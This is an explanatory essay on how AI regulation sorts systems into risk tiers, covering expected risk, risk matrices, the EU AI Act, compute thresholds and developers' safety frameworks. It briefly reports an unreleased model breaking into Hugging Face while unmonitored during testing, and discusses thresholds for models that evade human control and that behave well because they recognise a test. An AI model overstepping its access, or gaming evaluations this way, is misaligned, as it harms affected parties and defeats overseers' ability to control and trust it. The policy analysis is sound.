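The expected risk from a possible harm E is its probability, P(E), multiplied by its severity, s(E). For example, systems A and B might each have one possible harm. A's harm has a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 10, so its expected risk is 4. B's harm has a probability of 0.002 and a severity of 1,000, so its expected risk is 2. By this measure, A is twice as risky as B.

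A severity-first rule can reverse this. The regulator estimates probability only for systems above some level of severity. If that level is 100, the regulator examines B further but not A. Gasiola and colleagues also describe the opposite, a probability-first rule, and say that the order matters. The order makes no difference if a system must have a severity above 100 and a probability above 0.001 to be in the high tier, because the same systems qualify whichever the regulator checks first. It matters when the first check is strict, because a strict check on probability would discard B before the regulator considered the severity of its harm.

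The best argument for expected risk is that it minimises total harm over many decisions. If a regulator oversees a thousand systems like A and a thousand like B, and the estimates are right, the first group will do about 4,000 units of harm and the second about 2,000. A regulator that spends its whole budget on the B systems leaves the larger harm unaddressed, and people harmed by the A systems could reasonably object.

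But the estimates may well be wrong, particularly the small ones. A probability estimated at 0.002 could easily be 0.02, but an estimate of 0.4 can't be ten times too low, because no probability exceeds 1. If B's true probability is 0.02, its expected risk is 20, five times that of A. The averaging argument also gets weaker when a single event is so bad that there will be no chance to make up for it later.

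Hansson considers it "normatively controversial" to weigh harms by their probability, even when the numbers are right, because some people give priority to preventing large, improbable accidents. Hansson quotes a calculation for nuclear power in which the worst meltdown normally considered would kill 50,000 people, with a probability of one in 100 million per reactor-year. The expected toll is 0.0005 deaths per reactor-year, only about 2% of the average health effects of reactor accidents. If harms are weighed by probability, the other 98% deserves most of the attention. Someone who accepts every figure could still think that preventing the loss of 50,000 people at once should come first.

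A serious problem with severity-first rules is that people can imagine a catastrophe resulting from almost anything. In 1969 the journal *Nature* printed a letter warning that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, might convert all the natural water on Earth and end life. Hansson notes that if scientists had heeded the warning, nobody would have repeated the experiments and found that polywater does not exist. So even a regulator who puts severity first has to decide how probable, or at least how plausible, a catastrophe must be before taking it into account.

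### Balancing risk against purpose and burden

Gasiola and colleagues think expected risk alone can't explain how the AI Act sorts systems, because the Act also balances that risk, first against a system's purpose and then against the burden of regulation.

The first step weighs the system's purpose, which might be to serve the public or to exercise a company's own right to do business, against the possible harm. The result is the risk the system would pose if nobody regulated it. The paper's example is the medical and safety exception to the ban on inferring employees' emotions. Software used for these purposes may interfere with the employee just as much, but the paper argues that protecting someone's life or health justifies moving it from the prohibited tier to the high-risk tier.

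In the second step, the assessor compares the costs and benefits of avoiding the risk by banning the system, reducing it by imposing duties, or accepting it. The assessor should choose the lowest tier that leaves an acceptable balance.

This is a plausible account of the law, but it makes a tier hard to reproduce. A second assessor would need to know how much weight the first gave each consideration, and EU legislators never published any weights.

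Gasiola and colleagues also argue that the AI Act implicitly puts severity before probability. They say the list of high-risk uses contains only uses with severe effects, and that probability is considered later, in the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk. They cite the ban on live facial recognition by police, which applies without any estimate of probability.

The ban is not clear evidence that the Act follows a severity-first rule. Such a rule gives different results from an expected-risk rule when a harm is severe but unlikely. When police scan every face in a public square, the interference with privacy is certain, so an expected-risk rule could ban the practice too. The exemption is not clear evidence either, because under the Commission's draft guidelines, assessors check what task a system performs and do not estimate its risk separately. Legislators may have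 been thinking mainly of severity, but the text of the Act is consistent with more than one rule.

### Risk hacking

Providers have a reason to exploit these ambiguities because a lower tier means fewer duties. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". A provider can do it without lying, by measuring probability per conversation instead of per year, reporting the observed frequency after only a few tests, and multiplying the result by severity so that a rare disaster looks minor. A provider whose system passed 300 tests without a failure could report a probability of zero and therefore a risk of zero.

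Some rules give providers more room than others to adjust risk estimates in their own favour. The draft guidelines on the high-risk list leave little room, though a provider can still try to describe its product as a clerical aid. The bans that apply only if a system is "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm leave more. Providers of high-risk systems also have to judge for themselves whether the risk that remains after their safeguards is acceptable.

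Canada's system avoids some of these problems by fixing the questions and weights in advance, and by making departments publish their answers. But the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells officials who don't know an answer to select the option with the lowest score. A department that hasn't investigated a danger can therefore get a lower tier for its system than one that looked and found it. The Secretariat can ask for documents to support an answer, but giving unknown answers the highest score would be simpler.

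Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations, since they don't think any single one suits every case. This would make hacking much harder to hide, because a regulator who sees 0, 0.3% and 1% side by side will know that the zero depends on the interpretation chosen. Somebody still has to decide which of the three estimates determines the tier, and Gasiola and colleagues accept that the choice of method is political.

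### What goes wrong in a risk matrix

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of a calculation. The matrix is a grid with rows for probability and columns for severity, and each cell has a colour, typically green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that these grids can rank risks in the wrong order.

A risk matrix can rate one harm above another that has a higher expected risk, which is probability multiplied by severity. Suppose a matrix has two rows and two columns, and both axes run from 0 to 1 with a cut at 0.5. A harm with a probability of 0.51 and a severity of 0.51 is above both cuts, so it is red, the higher rating. A harm with a probability of 0.49 and a severity of 0.99 is above only the severity cut, so it is yellow, even though its expected risk is about 0.49 and the red harm's is about 0.26.

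Every risk matrix will separate some equal risks and group together some very unequal ones, wherever its cell boundaries are placed. This is because points with the same product of probability and severity lie on a curve, while the edges of the cells are straight lines. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

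Cox then worked out what a matrix needs to be minimally trustworthy, and *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the management blog Eight to Late, explains the reasoning step by step. The weakest requirement is that every point in a red cell must have a higher product than every point in a green one. If a red cell shared an edge with a green cell, an equal-risk curve would run through both, and some points in the green cell would have higher products than some points in the red one. Red and green cells therefore cannot share an edge, so the matrix needs at least three colours.

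Cox added two more requirements. A small increase in probability and severity shouldn't take a harm straight from green to red, and equal risks should have the same colour as far as a grid allows. With three rows, three columns and three colours, only one pattern meets all the requirements. Every cell with the lowest probability or the lowest severity is green, the cell with the highest probability and severity is red, and the other three are yellow.

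If the cuts are at one-third and two-thirds, this pattern makes the whole bottom row green, including the cell that covers the worst possible outcome at a probability of just under one in three. Many people would reject that, and a regulator who puts severity first would surely colour the cell red. Doing so would break Cox's rules, but those rules assume that risk is probability times severity. A regulator can use the theorem to check whether a matrix agrees with that formula, but not to decide whether to use the formula.

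Risk matrices perform worst when more severe harms are less likely. Suppose that probability and severity always add up to 0.75. A harm with a severity of 0.6 and a probability of 0.15 has a product of 0.09, and the two-by-two grid rates it yellow. A harm with 0.375 for both has a product of about 0.14, but the grid rates it green. Every yellow harm on this line has a lower product than every green one, so choosing between them at random would work better than following the colours. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, which are common because people work hard to prevent the most serious accidents.

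*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested this on twelve infections patients could catch from donated blood in Canada. Rarer infections tended to be more severe, with a rank correlation of −0.81, but the matrix still put the real infections in a sensible order. It rated the Epstein-Barr virus, with a risk score of 90, as medium and the TT virus, with a score of 3, as low. The low category was very coarse, with scores from 0.003 to 3. Cox's reversal appeared only after the researchers added four invented data points that fitted the general trend, so the problem is real but didn't affect the original twelve infections.

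Their data also show how much the scores depend on the severity scale. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and a frequency of one in a million, for a product of 0.1. They gave Epstein-Barr a severity of 100 and a frequency of 0.9, for a product of 90, so by their scoring it was 900 times as great a risk as HIV. Readers who accept the frequencies could still doubt this result if they think that HIV is much more than a thousand times worse than Epstein-Barr, or that severity should take priority over frequency.

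Vatanpour and colleagues still don't want to abandon matrices, because they think a matrix is useful for getting staff to discuss what could go wrong, as long as it isn't the sole basis for decisions. They also mention a partial fix from drinking-water safety in Alberta, where assessors score each hazard numerically for frequency and consequence, then multiply the scores to place the hazard in the grid. This probably avoids the worst reversals, but it depends on the scores being right.

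Coarse scales are easiest to justify when they are used for screening. A regulator with a thousand systems and the staff to examine a hundred could use a matrix to choose the hundred, then correct any wrong colours it found when examining them. Coarse scales are harder to justify when the colour determines a provider's duties, because a provider whose system is wrongly rated green has no reason to ask for a review, and the people the system might harm may never learn that a matrix was used.

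## Tiers for the most capable AI models

The EU's lists and Canada's questionnaire both start from a system's purpose. That works badly for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because one model can summarise a lease, write software and answer questions about viruses, and its provider can't list every use in advance. Some dangers also arise before a model is released, for instance if thieves copy it. Legislators and developers therefore sort these models by what they can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability that puts a model in a higher tier.

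### The compute threshold

The AI Act has a tier for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers must test these models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers.

Engineers often estimate the total with a simple formula:

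Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the 10^25 threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Two engineers with the same records would almost always agree on whether a model crosses the threshold, and a provider can work this out before training starts.

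Legislators chose operations as a proxy for ability, and whether the proxy works is an empirical question. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo that came out of a meeting of experts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) think developers can predict the abilities of most high-risk models reasonably well from their computing power, data and design. They make exceptions for models that specialise in a field such as biology, and for "reasoning" models, which improve by doing more computation on each answer. A small biology model could be dangerous and still be far below 10^25 operations.

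The Act makes some allowance for this. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the European Commission can place a model below the threshold in the tier or change the threshold itself.

Better evidence about training compute as a proxy wouldn't show that the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is the right one. California's law on frontier AI uses 10^26, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU threshold but below California's. Legislators in both places could agree about everything such a model can do and still disagree about whether it is worse to impose rules on a harmless model or to fail to impose them on a dangerous one.

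Another difficulty is that the legal definition behind the number is relative. Systemic risk has to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As the best models improve, an older model's abilities may stop counting as high-impact, although it can do as much harm as before. The number itself is fixed, so as engineers learn to train models more efficiently, new models below it can become as capable as earlier models above it.

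### What the Code of Practice asks of providers

Counting operations determines only which providers have extra duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, explains how a provider can meet those duties. The Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof that a provider has complied with the Act.

The Code tells providers to make their own tiers. Under Measure 4.1, a provider must define tiers for each systemic risk it has identified, and the tiers must:

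- refer to what the model can do, though they may also refer to the model's tendencies or to estimates of risk;
- be measurable;
- include at least one tier that the model has not reached.

The last requirement ensures that a provider always defines a tier its model has not yet reached. Without it, a provider could describe only the tiers its model had already passed, and no future ability would trigger any action. Providers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached.

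Even when a model's effects can be measured, assigning it to a tier can require a value judgement. Suppose a tier covers models that "significantly" help novices to make a known biological weapon. Researchers could give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, and ask both to do a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. If 15% of the first group and 10% of the second succeed, the researchers have measured a five-point difference, but whether that difference is significant is a judgement, which the Code leaves to the provider.

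The provider must then apply a safety margin, in case its tests missed some of the model's abilities, the model improves later or the safeguards fail. The Hugging Face breach shows why this margin is needed. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

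Samwald and colleagues call for an "appropriate" margin, meaning one that is suitable and necessary for the purpose, but they don't say how wide it should be. They also require an estimate of the probability and severity of each risk, but they accept a number, a word such as "moderate", or a risk matrix, which has the defects Cox found in such matrices.

Finally, the provider may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and it must explain why. The EU's AI Office receives the provider's framework and a report on each model, so it can challenge weak reasoning. But the Code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so two honest providers with the same test results could follow every step and still disagree about whether to release a model.

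Providers can skip some of this work if a new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the older one on every relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. Outsiders could check the scores fairly easily, but the comparison shows that the new model is acceptable only if the old one was. A model can qualify as the reference because it was on the market before the Code came out, as long as the provider knows enough about it and nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. For those older models, the Code in effect treats the existing level of risk as tolerable.

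### The developers' frameworks

AI companies wrote capability thresholds before the EU did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces parts of the EU, California and New York laws to these company frameworks.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In August 2026, according to Constantin, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI was still using the old thresholds on 1 September. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

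| Harm | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | None | Two thresholds | Threshold |
| AI that automates AI research | One threshold | Two thresholds | Thresholds |
| Models that evade human control | One threshold | Under research, no thresholds | Exploratory |
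| Manipulation | None | None | Exploratory threshold |

The companies agree most about weapons. Anthropic's lower threshold covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's covers models that give such people "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. A company may still address a harm where the table has a blank. Anthropic, for example, says its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it deals with other concerns through its usage rules and research.

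OpenAI has two thresholds, "High", which requires safeguards before a model's release, and "Critical", which requires them during development. OpenAI says it will halt development of a model at the Critical threshold until it has specified those safeguards. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI put a model at the Critical threshold for the first time, because with the right tools Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

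The wording of the thresholds leaves room for interpretation. A model reaches High for cyberattacks if it automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this wording vague and points out that AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates anything. Such a model might do great damage without reaching the High threshold.

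OpenAI doesn't assign a model's tier on test scores alone. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet EU and Californian rules, the company sets pass marks for its tests in advance. A low score can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. Staff then consider expert opinion, outside tests and how sound the methods were, and make a "holistic judgment". Two laboratories could therefore get the same scores for a model and still put it in different tiers.

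Anthropic has moved even further from fixed tests. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because these might miss new dangers or raise false alarms. It also dropped a rule requiring a sixfold buffer between its models and the next threshold, saying that the science couldn't yet support a precise figure. These are good reasons, since a reproducible test is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. But the change makes it harder for outsiders to check the result. Anthropic admits that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

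According to GovAI, the original version of Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. Anthropic concluded in 2025 that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and it now uses the levels only to describe its present safeguards. For future models, it lists what the whole industry should do at each threshold. It promises some measures of its own at each one, but says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. Because Anthropic now commits to less in advance, its thresholds are weaker tiers than before, however well it measures its models.

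### When does AI research count as automated?

The thresholds for AI that does AI research include numbers, which makes them easy to compare. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). Anthropic also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if improvements in hardware and methods together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, a doubled pace would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

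OpenAI and Anthropic could agree on every measurement of a model and still put it in different tiers. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. Suppose automation made AI progress three times as fast by both companies' baselines, and looked likely to speed it up further. Anthropic would say the model had crossed its threshold, but OpenAI would not unless it also thought it had a superhuman researcher.

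Anthropic has also had to decide whether its threshold is crossed when AI speeds up research but something else slows it down. In July 2026 it said it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. The same model could therefore be below the threshold during a chip shortage and above it afterwards. That may be sensible, because Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration, but it makes this "capability" threshold depend partly on conditions outside the model. The company says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

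The tiers also depend on how a model is used. Anthropic's threshold for models that might evade human control applies only to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could keep a model below that threshold by giving it less access, without changing its abilities.

### Risk compared with what?

A threshold can apply to a model's total risk or to the increase in risk over some baseline. OpenAI compares the help a model gives would-be weapon makers with the help they could get from the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold covers models that could replace scarce experts, and its baseline is what a team could have done with only the best AI models of 2023.

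Measuring new models against an old baseline stops small increases from adding up unnoticed. Suppose 2% of novices could complete a dangerous task with 2021 tools, and each new model adds two percentage points. The share would reach 10% with the fourth model and 12% with the fifth. If the threshold is an increase of five points, the fifth model crosses it when compared with the 2021 tools, but not when compared with the fourth model.

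Developers may also compare themselves with their rivals. Anthropic used to promise to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever other companies did. It dropped this promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on. Anthropic still promises to say when a model's absolute risk is significant. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same danger, it needs approval from Anthropic's board and from a trust that helps oversee the company.

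Absolute and marginal risk are both matters of fact, even if they are hard to estimate, but facts don't determine which should decide the tier. If tiers depend on marginal risk, five companies can each release a model that could help with an attack, and each can truthfully offer the excuse that it has added little to what the other four already made possible. Using absolute risk instead may lead a company to give up a useful product without making anyone safer, because attackers will use a rival's model.

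### Manipulation as a test case

Companies' lists of harms differ on manipulation, even though the companies have access to the same research. This suggests that the choice of harms is not purely technical.

OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework in 2023 but removed the category in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, under a headline saying that mass manipulation and disinformation were no longer a "critical risk". Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold five months later for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Samwald and colleagues include harmful manipulation among the four risks that every provider following the Code must assess, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

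OpenAI has published five criteria for the harms it tracks most closely. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Evidence can do much to show whether a harm is plausible or new. But a harm counts as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A campaign that swung a national election without causing mass casualties would not count unless someone could trace economic losses of that size to it. Experiments on a model's persuasiveness could not change that, because the definition measures severity only in casualties and economic damage.

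The measurability criterion also affects which harms make the list. A company can't usefully test for a harm it doesn't know how to measure, which is a practical reason to leave that harm out, even though it may be terrible.

OpenAI's framework for EU and Californian rules does cover manipulation. It also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Comparing OpenAI's two frameworks is more informative than comparing two companies, because the models, staff and evidence are the same. The main difference is that one document sets out the company's own priorities, while the other responds to what legislators consider harmful.

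OpenAI's public summary gives three tiers for each of the four risks on the Code's list except manipulation, for which it gives none and calls the company's approach "exploratory". This appears to conflict with Measure 4.1, which lets providers use something other than tiers only for risks outside that list, though the full document may contain more. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release is often a better defence against influence campaigns than testing it beforehand. This is plausible, since a campaign involves many messages and may leave a pattern that investigators can spot. However, a reason to choose a different safeguard doesn't show that the harm matters less.

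The companies could have different lists even if they shared the same values. Anthropic may think its usage rules deal with manipulation well enough, and Google DeepMind may be more optimistic about testing for it. Those are partly disagreements about facts, which research could narrow. The severity bar is harder to explain as a disagreement about facts.

### From a test score to an estimate of harm

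Caputo and colleagues want tiers to depend less on capabilities and more on expected harm. A capability test shows whether a model can do something dangerous, but not how many people would use it for that, whether they would succeed or how much damage they would do. It also gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, because testers may not find everything. Risk managers in nuclear power and aviation try to quantify the probability and severity of accidents, and the memo recommends doing the same for AI wherever possible.

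They think cyberattacks are the best place to start. Companies have long experience of managing the risk, and victims already report many attacks. They also expect AI to exploit weak systems before it can break into strong ones, so small harms should give some warning of large ones.

A simplified model, with invented numbers, shows how such an estimate works:

Expected yearly harm = criminal groups × attacks per group × chance of success × loss per successful attack

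Suppose that without AI there are 200 groups, each making five attacks a year with a 2% chance of success, and that a successful attack costs $3 million. The expected harm is 200 × 5 × 0.02 × $3 million, or $60 million a year. A developer finds that its new model can solve 40 of 100 hacking problems. Experts think the model would raise the number of groups to 260, the attacks per group to eight and the chance of success to 3%. Expected harm would then be about $187 million a year, an increase of $127 million.

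The developer measured the test score. Police and insurance records could supply the number of past attacks and the average loss, although some victims don't report attacks. But the formula doesn't include the test score, so experts had to judge what solving 40 problems would mean for criminals attacking real companies, which may improve their defences in response. If the experts had put the chance of success at 2.5% instead of 3%, the increase would have been $96 million. With a cut-off at $100 million of added harm, that half-point difference in their estimate would change the tier.

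Errors in the four inputs also multiply, so if each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true harm could be anywhere from about $12 million to $3 billion a year. Those extremes assume that every error goes the same way, but the uncertainty is still a good reason to publish a range as well as a single figure.

The choice of baseline also makes a large difference. If rival models had already raised the expected harm to $170 million, the new model would add only $17 million. So from the same estimates, the developer could report a total of $187 million, an increase of $127 million over a world without AI, or an increase of $17 million over a world with only the rival models.

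Even so, the calculation is more useful than a rating of "High". Someone who thinks 260 groups is too many can use a lower number and see how much the result changes. Developers can also use the calculation to estimate the benefit of a safeguard. A filter that lowered the chance of success from 3% to 2.5% would prevent about $31 million of expected harm a year, which a developer could compare with the filter's cost. Caputo and colleagues suggest giving developers a risk budget like this and letting them choose the cheapest safeguards that meet it. Regulators who don't trust developers to choose could require particular safeguards instead.

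### Where numbers fail

For some harms, numerical estimates would have too wide a range of error to be useful. Caputo and colleagues put loss of control in this group for now because its possible outcomes vary so much. They think damage to fundamental rights, or to the flow of reliable information in a society, may be qualitative by nature.

In these cases, the memo recommends using scenarios, where assessors describe a harmful outcome in detail and make it the top tier, with partial versions of it as lower tiers. For election interference, the top tier might be a model that can run a national campaign without anyone detecting it, and a lower tier might be a model that can run campaigns that platforms usually detect. Assessors could test which description fits a model, but someone would still have to choose the scenarios and rank them. If scenarios don't work either, the memo recommends capability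 thresholds.

Verbal estimates of likelihood can be as hard to combine as numerical ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, pervasive and undetected tendency to act against human intentions. It supports this with four claims, two that the problem is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together these could justify "very unlikely" if they are independent. They provide much less support if they share a weakness, such as models behaving well because they recognise a test, since all four could then be wrong at once.

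Caputo and colleagues would like tiers to account for a model's benefits, but they see no sound way yet to compare a medical breakthrough or less loneliness with deaths in a terrorist attack. They recommend focusing on harm until measurement improves. Anthropic already makes this comparison, explaining in its risk reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve that conclusion.

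None of these methods determines where the cut-off should be. Caputo and colleagues give the example of a system with an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one, which people might accept, and another with chances of 95% and 5%, which they might not. The memo says the cut-off between the two should depend on the source of the risk and on how much risk society will tolerate. It suggests beginning to measure that tolerance through surveys or studies of the risks people already accept. AI companies have the expertise to estimate the risks, but competition gives them a reason to be lenient, so the memo would leave the decision about how much risk to accept to governments and public debate.

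## Deciding what counts as harm and how severe it is

Legal lists, points systems and capability thresholds all depend on earlier decisions about which harms matter and how bad each one is. Death should be the easiest harm to rate, because almost everyone agrees that it is severe and officials can count deaths.

### Counting deaths

Slovic (1999), in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, argued that danger is real, in that machines and chemicals kill people, but that risk is "socially constructed". On this view, people invented the concept of risk to help them cope with danger, and they have to choose how to measure risk.

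Slovic's *The Risk Game* gives an example from a 1982 book by Richard Wilson and Edmund Crouch. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in coal mining fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per employee.

Deaths per ton of coal can fall while deaths per miner rise if each miner produces more coal. Suppose a country mines 100 million tons a year with 100,000 miners, of whom 100 die in accidents. Twenty years later it mines the same amount with 40,000 miners, of whom 44 die. Deaths per million tons have fallen from 1 to 0.44, but deaths per thousand miners have risen from 1 to 1.1.

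Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, say that deaths per ton is the better measure for a nation that needs a certain amount of coal, while a labour leader may care more about deaths per employee. Somebody has to choose the measure, because the death records don't show which one to use. The number of deaths is still a matter of fact, and in the invented example it is 44 whichever measure is chosen.

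An objectivist could add that each rate is the right measure for a different decision. Someone deciding whether to become a miner should look at deaths per employee, and a government choosing between coal and gas might look at deaths per unit of energy. That seems right to me, but a regulator who has to put coal mining in a single tier must still choose which decision the tier should inform.

 

Slovic points out that even counting deaths involves a value judgement, because it treats all deaths as equal. A death at 20 counts the same as a death at 80, whereas measuring lost life expectancy makes the death at 20 worse. A count also doesn't distinguish a sudden death from one that follows years of painful illness, or the death of someone who chose a dangerous activity from that of a bystander who got nothing from it. But the choice between the two measures often makes no difference. For example,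 if one medical system kills more patients than another in every age group, it is worse by both death count and lost life expectancy.

Slovic also describes an experiment by McNeil, Pauker and colleagues, who asked people to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. One group read the chances of survival, such as a 68% chance of being alive a year after surgery, and 18% of them chose radiation. Another group read the same odds expressed as chances of dying, and 44% chose radiation. The wording swayed physicians as easily as everyone else. The two groups had the same facts and presumably similar values, so some of the variation in people's judgements of severity comes from wording rather than from facts or values. Showing assessors both wordings might reduce this variation.

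Slovic concludes that risk is like a game, with rules that people must negotiate for each problem. On this view, probability and severity are only two of the features that might matter, along with fairness and whether people chose to run the risk. On the traditional view, a risk may have those other features, but they are not part of what makes it a risk. The coal example doesn't settle this dispute, because both of its measures are rates of death. A traditional analyst could accept the example and still define risk as probability combined with severity.

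### Rival readings of rights

AI laws also cover harms that are much harder to count. Recital 48 of the EU AI Act lists rights that AI systems could affect, including the right to a fair trial and the rights of children, and says assessors should also consider environmental protection when they judge severity.

Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people can reasonably interpret rights and values such as dignity, privacy, fairness and the common good in different ways, and that an assessor has to choose an interpretation before rating any harm.

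One legal test of dignity, the "object formula", forbids treating people as mere objects for other people's ends. Software that scores job applicants using data about other people might fail this test, because it ignores what is individual about each applicant. Or it might pass, since human officials have long sorted people by numbers. Orwat and colleagues say that nobody has yet developed the concept far enough to give risk assessors usable criteria.

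Privacy can mean control over one's personal data, or the freedom to form an identity and act without inhibition. The second reading draws on a 1983 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Some popular privacy metrics measure something narrower than either. For example, k-anonymity checks that each person in a dataset looks the same as at least k − 1 others. Even if a city stored its camera data in a form that passes this check, residents might stay away from protests because they feel watched. An assessor who equates privacy with anonymity would find little harm in this case, but one who follows the German court could find serious harm.

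The common good is the vaguest of these values. It might include the trust people need to use public services, or the cost-sharing that personalised health services could undermine. Orwat and colleagues complain that the AI Act takes no account of how risks and benefits are distributed across society. They also question why the media are missing from its list of high-risk areas. Researchers could measure how much AI affects the news, but legislators would still have to decide whether a less informed public is a harm the list should cover.

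### Two measures of fairness

Fairness is easier to put into numbers, but different ideas of fairness produce different numbers. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B. Fifty applicants in group A are qualified, but only 20 in group B, perhaps because fewer of them could afford the training. The employer tries two systems:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
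| Selected from group A | 30, all qualified | 30, all qualified |
| Selected from group B | 30, of whom 20 are qualified | 12, all qualified |
| Share of all applicants selected | A 30%, B 30% | A 30%, B 12% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | A 60%, B 100% | A 60%, B 60% |

Demographic parity, a fairness measure, compares the shares of all applicants selected from each group. Dividing the lower share by the higher gives 1 for System 1 and 0.4 for System 2, so System 1 is fairer by this measure. Equal opportunity compares the shares of qualified applicants selected from each group. The same calculation then gives 0.6 for System 1 and 1 for System 2, so System 2 is fairer by that measure. If a regulator applied a cut-off of 0.8, each system would pass on one measure and fail on the other.

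The disagreement is partly about facts. If group B has fewer qualified applicants only because the employer's test of who is qualified is biased, applying equal opportunity reproduces the bias, and better evidence about the test could show this. But if the test is accurate and the gap comes from unequal access to training, people who agree on those facts can still disagree about whether an employer should compensate for that unequal access.

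Requiring a perfect score on both measures wouldn't solve the problem. System 1 could meet that requirement by replacing eight of the qualified people it selected from group B with eight unqualified people from the same group. It would then select 30% of all applicants and 60% of qualified applicants from each group, but this doesn't seem to make it fairer.

The study of GritLM's job rankings avoided this conflict because its candidates were equally qualified by design. The two measures are the same when all candidates are equally qualified, which is rare among real applicants.

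Both measures also compare groups, but some people think fairness is about individuals. Orwat and colleagues cite a Finnish tribunal that objected to a lender's automated credit decisions partly because the lender judged one person's creditworthiness by statistics about other people. A lender could score perfectly on both measures and still face that objection.

### Objections to a single number

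Orwat and colleagues accept that numbers make it easier to set cut-offs, compare designs and monitor a system over time. But they object to adding up harms to rights, partly because any total depends on the weight given to each harm. Suppose one system scores 3 for harm to privacy and 1 for discrimination, and another scores 1 and 2. With equal weights, the first system is worse, by 4 to 3. If discrimination counts three times as much, the second is worse, by 7 to 6. Someone who sees only the totals may mistake them for a scientific finding.

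The right weights may also vary with the setting. In medicine, missing a disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm, but in criminal law, convicting an innocent person is usually worse than acquitting a guilty one. Fixed penalties for false positives and false negatives would therefore suit one of these settings badly.

Assessors may also neglect whatever they don't measure. A team trying to improve a fairness score may concentrate on the training data and forget to ask how staff will use the system, or whether the employer should use one at all. Outsiders often can't check the numbers, because providers hold most of the information about actual harms.

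These are good reasons to distrust a bare total, but verbal ratings have most of the same problems. An assessor who calls a system's overall harm "high" has also weighed privacy against discrimination, but without writing down the weights. Critics can at least see and dispute the weights in a published formula.

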